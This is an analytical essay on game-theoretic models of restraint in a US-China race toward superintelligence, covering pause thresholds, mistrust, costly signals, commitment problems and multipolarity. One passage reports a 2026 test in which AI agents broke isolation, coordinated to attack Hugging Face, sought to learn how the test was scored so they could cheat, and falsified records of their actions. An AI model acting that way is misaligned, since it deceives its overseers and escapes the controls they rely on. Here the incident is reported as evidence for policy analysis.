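In a world with many powers, only one can be the frontrunner, and in the model the laggards are the ones reluctant to stop. The further behind a state is, the higher *C* must be before it stops voluntarily, up to a limit of about 2.5 with the settings above. Racing alone raises the chance of winning by about a third for a state at parity, but more than doubles it for a state far behind.

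Even when doubled, however, a tiny chance of winning remains tiny. If *C* = 1 and the frontrunner pauses, a laggard 0.2 behind gains 0.038 by racing, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. A laggard 1 behind gains only 0.003. If a laggard's government valued a safe victory at $10 trillion, the chance to race would be worth about $375 billion at a gap of 0.2, $32 billion at a gap of 1, and $200 million at a gap of 2. The last figure is less than a fifth of the budget of India's AI programme.

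The laggard's racing also harms the frontrunner more than it benefits the laggard, by a factor of about six at a gap of 0.2 and three at a gap of 1. In principle, the frontrunner could pay the laggard to stop and still be better off. For India or Brazil, which cannot train frontier models now, modest compensation might be enough, such as access to other countries' models or help with public services. China is close enough to have a serious chance of winning, and payment is unlikely to persuade it to stop. A government that believes its survival depends on the race will not accept any payment to leave it, and one that does accept might race anyway.

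Distant laggards also have a reason to want restraint even without payment. When the frontrunner races, they bear the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe with almost no chance of winning. At a gap of 1 and *C* = 1, a joint pause is worth about 0.15 more to the laggard than a joint race, nearly 50 times what it could gain by racing alone. It should gladly give up racing in exchange for the frontrunner's restraint. But it has little to bargain with, because a frontrunner so far ahead would hardly change its plans to keep the laggard from racing.

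### Why other models give different answers

The pessimistic view draws heavily on an earlier model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI does no harm. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

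Suppose two teams each know exactly how capable the other is. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which would be worth about *s* − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower holds off only if *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader builds an AI that has a 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster.

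This bleak result depends on the scale of payoffs. Enmity stops at 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so no team ever regards disaster as worse than losing to its bitterest enemy. That amounts to fixing *C* at 0 in the later model, below the 0.76 at which a joint pause becomes stable at parity. Roussel and colleagues get their more hopeful result mainly by letting *C* rise. The two models agree that uncertainty can help. Armstrong and colleagues found the danger lowest when no team knew even its own capability. (They also found that more teams usually raise it.)

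The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a halt in which nobody builds ASI. A state that builds alone is certain to get there first, and then either wins or causes a catastrophe. The halt is stable if the probability of catastrophe exceeds *V*/(*V* + *D*), where *V* is how good winning would be and *D* how bad catastrophe would be, both compared with nobody building. This threshold is 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. How bad losing would be does not affect the threshold, because a state that expects its rival to comply does not expect to lose by holding back.

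At a 15 per cent risk, the essay's formula makes holding back in a state's interest only if catastrophe is at least 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, that corresponds to a *C* of about 2.3 on the scale used by Roussel and colleagues, three times their figure at parity. The whole difference arises because a state that races alone still loses about a third of the time in their example but never loses in the essay. An indefinite halt is closer to the essay's case, since a state that broke it in secret could take years to finish, while the lower threshold suits a short pause.

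Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, studied two identical countries for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to safety. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

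(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone. If accelerating raises its chance of coming first from 50 to 68 per cent, as in the earlier example at parity, restraint by both becomes stable once *c* exceeds 18 per cent of the first-mover's advantage. But a joint race remains stable however large *c* is. Both countries bear all of *c* as soon as one accelerates, so the other avoids none of it by holding back and only lowers its own chance of coming first. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the risk depends on who wins, so a frontrunner that will probably win can still make catastrophe less likely by being cautious. Harmony can therefore occur in their model but not in RAND's. Subversion cannot occur in RAND's either, because neither country is behind.

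Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Countries can then have reason to hold back despite a temptation to race, provided that the baseline pace earns more before AGI arrives. Suppose that accelerating alone offers a net gain of 2 if AGI arrives. When the chance of arrival is 10 per cent a round, the baseline pace has to earn 0.22 more each round to offset that gain. At 50 per cent a round, it has to earn 2 more. Restraint that depends on steady commercial returns therefore weakens as AGI gets closer, unless fear of the consequences also grows. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, likewise found that adding catastrophic risks that build up over time to the model could create conditions for cooperation.

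*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) goes furthest in the other direction. It accepts two beliefs that the case for racing depends on, that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about survival, but argues that these beliefs are reasons not to race. If ASI could disarm a nuclear power, a rival about to lose would have reason to attack the data centres first. If it could overwhelm a superpower's army, it would be just as dangerous to its owner once out of control. And whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes another path to war, arguing that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

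Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state, a joint race 1, racing alone 2 and holding back alone 0. (Their printed table swaps the last two, but their argument requires this order.) A state should then hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine, compared with two in three in the stag hunt described earlier. But the payoffs are only illustrative, and the threshold is low because a lone victory is set at a fifth of the value of joint restraint. A leader who thinks that his engineers can control ASI and that his rival will not attack would value a lone victory more highly.

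In another of their examples, which depends less on such numbers, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. An agreement that cut the risk of China building ASI to 5 per cent would reverse the decision without changing anyone's values.

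### How much is winning worth?

A smaller prize makes restraint easier for everyone. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the threshold drops from 0.76 to 0.23 at parity, and from 1.57 to 0.80 for a laggard 0.2 behind. The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to think *W* is below 1 for any state with a secure nuclear arsenal. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike, because nobody could test so complex an operation in advance and defenders could use decoys, move their weapons or disconnect their systems. If he is right, the winner of the race still could not safely invade the loser. That would also weaken the case for a preventive attack, and with it part of Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing.

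States can lower *W* themselves. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put resilience and avoiding disaster ahead of winning. A country that could withstand a rival's AGI would have less reason to race for its own.

Expert opinion divides along similar lines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance" doctrine, which holds that the first to build ASI will keep it under control and overpower everyone else. Its followers put *W* near 1 and the risk low, so they race. Followers of the "extinction" doctrine expect to lose control, so for them it hardly matters who wins. A third group expects AI to replace much human work without upsetting the balance of power. This group sees neither a decisive prize nor a catastrophe, and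 may oppose a pause simply because it delays the benefits.

All of these models assume that going slower is safer, but this is disputed. In the same collection as Fearon, Miles Brundage argues that competition makes developers cut corners. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which states cannot tell how close their rivals are, so a faster and more open race could be more stable. A government persuaded by Kreps might reject a pause however much it feared catastrophe.

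### What leaders believed in 2026

Governments act on their beliefs about these quantities, which may be wrong. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control has been rising since 2023. They cite warnings from leading researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's executive order on AI safety, and the declaration that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The evidence is more mixed than they suggest, because Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and signing a declaration of concern requires very little of a government.

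*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly. The essay also notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more. Their companies still race, which is consistent with a stag hunt in which each expects the others to continue, but also with leaders who put a very high value on winning. A reader of the essay pointed out that getting ASI soon might allow someone in power to live more or less indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years, and what wins the next one may not serve the country in the long run.

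China's clearest statement of concern about AI came from Xi Jinping at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. Xinhua's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reported that he asked how people can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He also stressed that AI must always remain under human control, according to Daily News' *Xi offers four observations on AI development governanance* (2026). But *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reported that the same appearance signalled a push to make AI a pillar of China's geopolitical strategy. It also came amid what DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* described as tit-for-tat cybersecurity measures aimed at frontier models. Xi may have come to see AI as both more dangerous and more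 worth competing for.

That same month, a test at the American company OpenAI produced striking new evidence about control. The test, which began on July 8, required tens of thousands of AI agents to break into software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, and had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks. Several noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages and turned the store into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files there, and some 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it. They also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and did so on a small scale in about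 7 per cent of the transcripts examined.

Two staff members and a contractor from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their data was also missing a small part of the activity. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot".

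The attack is stronger evidence of how likely developers are to lose control than of how bad that would be. Agents cheating on a test showed that a leading developer could fail to keep its agents isolated, and that the agents could organise themselves in ways it had not planned, but not that ASI would be catastrophic. A higher estimate of the risk can change a state's choice just as a higher *C* can. If a leader doubles its estimate of the risk from racing to 30 per cent, and racing still gains the same ground, the threshold for joining a pause at parity falls from 0.76 to about −0.12, so even a leader who thinks catastrophe no worse than defeat should want a joint pause.

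It is much less clear that the incident influenced either president. METR published its findings on August 26, almost six weeks after Xi's speech, so they cannot have prompted it. The September incident channel suggests that both governments take accidents seriously, but it requires neither to give up any capability, and Trump was still talking about winning that month. The two countries' continued racing does not prove that their leaders think the danger is small, because two evenly matched governments that both put *C* at 1 would prefer a joint pause but would still race if each expected the other to race.

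## How mistrust defeats restraint that both sides want

Two governments can both prefer a joint halt and still race, because each must act before it knows what the other will do. In the stag hunt described earlier, a state gets 4 for joint restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, it races unless it believes the chance that its rival holds back is at least two thirds.

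### What sets the threshold

The two-thirds figure depends on the cost of two possible mistakes. Let *a* be the value of joint restraint, *b* of racing alone, *c* of a joint race and *d* of holding back alone. A state should hold back when

*p* ≥ (*c* − *d*) / [(*a* − *b*) + (*c* − *d*)]

Here *c* − *d* is the loss from misplaced trust, or how much worse off a state is if it holds back while its rival races than if it had raced too. The loss from misplaced suspicion, *a* − *b*, is what a state loses by racing against a rival that holds back. In the example, these losses are 2 and 1, so a state needs odds of two to one that its rival will hold back before it will do the same.

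*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, lists changes that make states more likely to cooperate. Four of them alter the payoffs, by making joint restraint more rewarding, racing alone less rewarding, a joint race more costly, or being left behind less painful. In the example, moving any one of the four payoffs by a single point in the right direction cuts the threshold from two thirds to a half. Another change is a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate, which means a higher *p*.

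Each side's expectation that the other will hold back is fragile because it includes a guess about the other side's guess. Suppose Washington will hold back only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that Beijing will too. Washington thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that Beijing wants joint restraint and, if it does, an 80 per cent chance that it trusts Washington enough to act on that wish. The chance that Beijing holds back is then 64 per cent, so Washington races. If Beijing reasons the same way, it races as well, even though both governments want restraint and each believes that the other probably does.

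Promising to hold back may not help. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that in a game like this one, a state that has decided to race is still better off if its rival holds back, since it then gets 3 instead of 2. It will therefore promise restraint whatever it intends, so its rival learns nothing from the promise.

### Defences that look like threats

Jervis's article is best known for its account of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. The others respond in kind, and everyone may end up less secure, even if nobody wanted to attack. He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence. A fortress is reassuring on both counts, because it protects its owner and cannot be used to invade anyone. The dilemma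 is worst when attackers have the advantage and their weapons look just like a defender's.

Advanced AI does badly on the second condition. A model that helps its owner find and repair software flaws can also find and exploit flaws in a rival's software. Whether AI favours attackers is disputed. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe fears that AI could help design biological weapons or locate an enemy's missile submarines, as well as Fearon's doubts that it could disarm a nuclear power. They add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so each of two rivals could believe it would win a war.

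American and Chinese officials described the American lead in AI in opposite terms in late 2026. Treasury secretary Bessent said that American laboratories needed to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months earlier, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had said that fairness between the two countries meant "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent may want the lead only for protection, but it would look much the same to Beijing if he wanted it for dominance.

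Controls on chips create the same problem. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. On November 20, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected this remote access to be curtailed.

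Controls that leave China short of chips reduce the harm to the United States if it trusts China wrongly, because China could not get as far by cheating. If the controls raise the American payoff from holding back alone from 0 to 1, the United States needs only an even chance of Chinese restraint to hold back itself. But China also has a threshold. If the controls lower its estimate of the chance of American restraint from 70 to 60 per cent, China switches from holding back to racing, and the controls prevent mutual restraint even though they made restraint safer for the United States.

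The controls may also make it harder for Washington to enforce an agreement later. Before the September summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators generally expected further curbs to push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent offered some support for this when he said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it may buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, but if it catches up, a threat to cut off American chips will no longer deter it from breaking a deal.

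China has used the same tactic. It restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American tariffs, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) noted. Each country can therefore point to an essential input that the other has withheld.

### Motives and costly signals

A security dilemma can arise between states that both mean well. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), the political scientist Andrew Kydd examined what happens when a state does not know whether its rival means well. He treated trust as a belief about the other side's preferences. A trustworthy state prefers to return cooperation, as in the stag hunt, while an untrustworthy state prefers to exploit it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Neither state can see the other's preferences, so each has to infer them from behaviour.

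Kydd's remedy is the costly signal, a gesture that a trustworthy state is willing to make but an untrustworthy one would find too damaging to copy. He drew on the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew from Afghanistan and announced a cut of half a million troops without asking for anything in return. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have been unlikely to give up so many soldiers.

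Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how costly a signal must be. Suppose Washington starts with an even chance that Beijing is trustworthy. A trustworthy Beijing would certainly make some gesture, and an untrustworthy one would make it with probability *m*. After seeing the gesture, Washington should put the chance that Beijing is trustworthy at

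1 / (1 + *m*)

Suppose an untrustworthy government would make the same gesture nine times in ten. Washington's estimate of the chance that the other government is trustworthy then rises only from 50 to 53 per cent, compared with 80 per cent if an untrustworthy government would make the gesture one time in four. The estimate reaches the two-thirds threshold only if an untrustworthy government would make the gesture no more than half the time.

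Most of what the United States and China have done about AI fails this test, because a government determined to win the race could also attend a dialogue or answer a telephone. It might even want talks, because they reveal things about the other side. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say that safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little in them.

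Rendall and his co-authors suggest that states share safety research. They argue that every state has a reason to do so, because none wants its rival to lose control of ASI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors also think that sharing would signal cooperative intentions. By Kydd's test, though, their first argument weakens their second, because a state bent on winning would also want its rival's systems under control and so might share the same research. The gesture would be more convincing if the state sharing the research also gave up an advantage, for example by revealing how its most capable systems work.

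Hostile acts can be just as hard to interpret. For example, Washington has been angered by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). Distillation is a standard technique and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use to build competing models.

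If Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale, that is weak evidence about whether China would keep a restraint agreement. A country that was behind and wanted joint restraint would still have reason to distil its rival's models while no agreement existed. Distillation is better evidence of how the companies would treat a loosely worded agreement, since the law does not forbid the method. American chip controls are also weak evidence of American intentions, because a purely defensive United States might impose them as readily as one seeking dominance.

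Chinese suspicion is mainly that safety is a pretext for containment. When the two governments first held formal AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised China's misuse of AI and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions. Before the September 2026 summit, Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and predicted tighter controls on Chinese AI. Controls did tighten in November. Chinese opinion varies, however. After the leaders' May meeting in Beijing, Fudan University (2026) published an assessment that called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising.

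Xi connected the two issues in his September talks with Trump. He said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). In the same passage, he called for joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI. An American negotiator could read this as an attempt to get chips in return for cooperation on safety. A Chinese negotiator could reply that a country cannot ask for a partner's help while trying to keep that partner behind.

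### Promises that expire

Even states that are completely open about their motives cannot guarantee how they will act later. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would spare both of them the losses. One reason he gave is that states hide information and bluff. Another is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot bind its future self. A rival that is growing stronger may sincerely offer good terms today, but nothing will stop it from demanding better ones once it has the power. In Fearon's account, the declining state may therefore fight now, even if it expects no later attack, because it fears the peace terms it would eventually have to accept.

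An AI pause is open to the same objection. Suppose state B intends to keep a one-year agreement, but a technical advance during the year might give it so good an opening that it would break the deal. Let *h* be the chance of this, and suppose that state A would then end up with 0, the payoff from holding back alone. A's expected payoff from holding back falls from 4*p* to 4*p*(1 − *h*), while racing is still worth *p* + 2. A should therefore hold back only if

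*p* ≥ 2 / (3 − 4*h*)

| Chance that the deal breaks later | Trust that A needs at the start |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 91% |
| 25% | 100% |

If the chance is above 25 per cent, A races even if A is certain that B is sincere today, so better information about B's present motives cannot help.

Fast progress makes this worse because more can change before an agreement ends. If each month carries a 1 per cent chance of an advance that would break the deal, the risk over a year is 11 per cent, and A needs to be 79 per cent confident in B. If research then speeds up threefold, the risk over a year rises to 30 per cent, and even complete confidence in B is not enough. The two governments could bring the risk back to 11 per cent by agreeing to only four months at a time, but diplomacy is slow. Washington and Beijing agreed in May 2026 to hold new AI talks, and four months later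 they announced an incident channel whose staffing was still unclear in November.

AI that speeds up AI research would also make each shift in power larger. If a state could use a small lead to build systems that extend it, rivals might never catch up with the first state to break an agreement. Rendall and colleagues warn that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, could quickly give one state a decisive advantage. They also mention that advanced AI might help countries make binding commitments, which would ease the problem. No government has such a tool now.

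The United States and China have different reasons to fear a pause. Chinese open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index. If both countries agreed to stop at today's best level, China could keep working until it reached that level, so a four-month pause could erase the American lead. But the United States has about seven times China's computing power and could restart on a much larger scale if the agreement collapsed. China also has reason to wonder whether a future American president would keep the agreement. Jervis noted that new leaders can come to power with different aims, and Trump's revocation of Biden's order on AI safety is a recent example.

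Talks give China no extra time to catch up if both sides remain free to keep building, though American opponents of a deal often worry that talks, too, would help China in this way. The September dialogue carried no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted. Talks could help China indirectly if Washington delayed chip controls to protect a summit, but in November it tightened them three days before the leaders met. The worry is much better founded for a pause at a fixed level of capability, because the frontrunner would have to wait while the laggard caught up.

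### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American mistrust often rests on the belief that China is already racing to ASI. Rendall and colleagues doubt this because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach ASI first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that US-associated actors had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance through superintelligence. Some of those actors may believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would benefit from looser regulation.

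They do not think the United States has consistently raced either. Washington has repeatedly relaxed its chip controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of the H200. A government that expected the next few years to decide who dominates the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips it needs to compete. But their paper appeared in October 2026, a month before the new controls.

China's public behaviour is weaker evidence of restraint than the country's defenders suggest. China has a tenth of the world's new AI computing power, so it might look restrained simply because it is short of chips. If it had a secret ASI programme, it would not announce it. Following closely behind the leader could also be a sensible strategy if China hoped to overtake it at the end. Still, this record does not require Americans to assume that China has decided to race for ASI. A country can compete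 hard in chips, robots and commercial models and still want to stop short of systems that nobody can control.

The United States could cause China to race by wrongly doubting that it would hold back. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. In the stag hunt, if Washington wrongly puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 50 per cent, it races. Beijing sees this, lowers its own estimate of American restraint and races too. American officials would then appear to have been right, and nobody could tell from the outcome that China had been willing to hold back.

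### What Washington and Beijing agreed anyway

The two governments have still reached several understandings on AI. An understanding counts as restraint if it limits what a state may build or do, and as communication if it only changes what each side knows.

| Date | What the two sides agreed | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Restraint on use |
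| May 2026 | To hold new talks on AI safety | Communication |
| September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue | Communication |
| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Communication |
| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions that use AI | Restraint on use, by Bessent's account |

Biden and Xi made the 2024 statement in Lima, and both governments published it, but it provides no means of checking compliance. The temptation to automate a nuclear launch is real. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

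In September 2026, the governments issued separate texts about the dialogue and the channel. The Chinese version is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American one belongs to a fact sheet, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its AI passage is quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Both describe the purpose of the dialogue as exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and neither passage mentions a limit on capability. But the texts differ in several ways:

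- **Status.** The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue, while Beijing wrote that they agreed on its establishment.
- **Date.** The Americans expected the next exchange "by" November and the Chinese "in" November, so a meeting in October would have met only the American description.
- **Name.** The White House said that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

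The difference over the name suggests that each government was writing for its own public, and it could confuse any later talks on limiting ASI.

The summit's broader language hides a larger disagreement. Both governments had adopted the phrase "strategic stability" in May. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) describes the readouts of the May meeting as a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine. The September Chinese text bases the relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Wang Yi explained that respect includes accepting the other country's social system and core interests, and his definition of fairness rules out seeking a one-sided advantage. By that standard, the American policy of preserving a lead in AI is already unfair. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation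 and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership.

The dialogue and the channel could still reduce some kinds of mistrust. On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to guard against misunderstandings. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese computers, a prompt warning might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. But the governments have not made clear which incidents would require a warning. The channel also does not address the commitment problem, because an accurate account of an accident does not bind either side's future conduct. A planned memorandum between the two militaries on preventing and handling crises, which the Chinese text also mentions, would provide the same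 kind of communication.

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. On November 17, EconoTimes still described the talks as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed military AI there on November 19, but this was not the planned meeting of officials to compare testing methods.

The main source for what the presidents agreed in Shenzhen is Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might cover only the order to begin a campaign, which no army is close to leaving to a machine.

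On any of these readings, the understanding goes beyond nuclear weapons and limits what armies may do, so it counts as restraint and not only as communication. It may also require less of the human than the 2024 statement, which concerns human "control". For example, an officer who approved a hundred machine-chosen targets in a minute would be involved in the decision while having little control over it.

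## What changes with more than two powers

Most of the calculations so far have involved two states. People who doubt that restraint is possible often add that even if Washington and Beijing could agree, the rise of India and other powers would make any deal unmanageable. International relations scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether having more great powers makes the world safer, although they were mainly concerned with war.

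### The dispute over two poles and many

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that wars should become rarer and less intense as a bipolar world turns multipolar. They reasoned that a power's opponent on one issue would often be its ally on another, instead of the same two sides opposing each other in every quarrel, so lasting hostility would be less likely. They also reasoned that each power would have to divide its attention among more rivals. With six powers, each could give any one rival only a fifth of its attention on average, which would make it harder for any two to drive each other into an arms race.

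Waltz (1964), in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, took the opposite view, that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. The United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, so neither dared attack the other. Both were also strong enough to restrain their allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz agreed that a government facing many powers has to divide its attention, but he thought this made it more likely to miscalculate.

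Two decades later, Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* found some support for both sides by distinguishing bipolar power, where two states are far stronger than the rest, from bipolar alliances, where nearly all states belong to one of two hostile blocs. Wayman measured both among the major powers at roughly five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965 and found almost no correlation between them. When the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' capabilities, three quarters of the wars that broke out were small. When power was more evenly spread, three quarters were large, including both world wars. This favours Waltz. In the twentieth century, though, war tended to increase after alliances hardened into two blocs, which favours Deutsch and Singer, while in the nineteenth century it tended to decrease.

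The evidence is thin, because major wars are rare and the results depend on how researchers count poles. Haas (1970) concluded that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars, roughly the opposite of Wayman's finding. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found more war in the twentieth century when there were more blocs. Wayman objected that this method covered all states rather than just the major powers, so a bloc of Finland and Mongolia counted as much as NATO in 1960.

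Even a firm result about war might not apply to restraint on AI. In balance-of-power theory, states keep the peace by arming and forming alliances against whoever is growing too strong. If a rival is growing strong through AI, arming means building more AI, so the behaviour that preserves the balance is also the race that an agreement would have to stop. *Nuclear Technology, Multipolarity, and International Stability* (1966) noted a similar conflict between traditional theory, which favoured many poles, and arms-control theory, which generally treated each additional nuclear power as a threat to stability. Deutsch and Singer set aside any radical change in weapons, and ASI could be one. Their dispute with Waltz is therefore more useful for identifying mechanisms than for deciding which number of poles is most stable.

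### More pairs, more exits, more suspects

The number of pairs among *n* powers is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so two powers form one pair, three form three, and six form fifteen. Each pair can have its own dispute, and a term that settles one may worsen another. India might accept being behind the United States in AI but refuse a limit that kept it behind China. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) identifies the number of players as one of three main conditions for cooperation between states, along with the payoffs and how much the players care about their future dealings. More players make bargaining and punishment harder and defection more likely.

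The commitment problem also grows with the number of partners. In the stag hunt used earlier, a state races if the chance that its partner will later break the deal exceeds 25 per cent, even if it fully trusts that partner today. If any one partner can wreck the deal, the 25 per cent limit applies to the chance that at least one of them breaks it. With two partners, the limit is about 13 per cent each, and with five it is under 6 per cent.

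It is also harder to tell who committed a breach when more states are involved. A state that has kept to a two-party deal knows that the other party broke it, provided that a state was responsible, but in a six-party deal it has five suspects. Suppose inspectors find traces of a secret training run that are four times as likely if state B was responsible as if any other suspect was. If all suspects seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that B is guilty is 80 per cent with two suspects but only 50 per cent with five. Governments would hesitate to punish B on a 50 per cent chance, and a state planning to cheat could count on that hesitation.

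### How much trust several partners require

In the two-party stag hunt, a state holds back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its partner will. Suppose it now has *k* partners, a single defector spoils the deal, and it trusts each partner with probability *q*. If the partners decide independently, it should hold back when

*q*^*k* ≥ 2/3

With two partners, *q* must be at least 82 per cent, and with five at least 92 per cent. If a government thinks each of five partners is 80 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all five will comply is only 33 per cent.

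Partners may not decide independently, however. The same accident could frighten them all, or the same inspections could reassure them all. Suppose there is a chance *r* that the partners all make the same choice, and that otherwise they decide separately. The chance that all hold back is then

*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*^*k*

The deal might also survive a defector. This table shows how much a state needs to trust each partner under three sets of assumptions, with *r* at one half in the middle column.

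| Partners | Independent, one defector spoils the deal | Same choice half the time, one defector spoils the deal | Independent, deal survives one defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | – |
| 2 | 82% | 76% | 42% |
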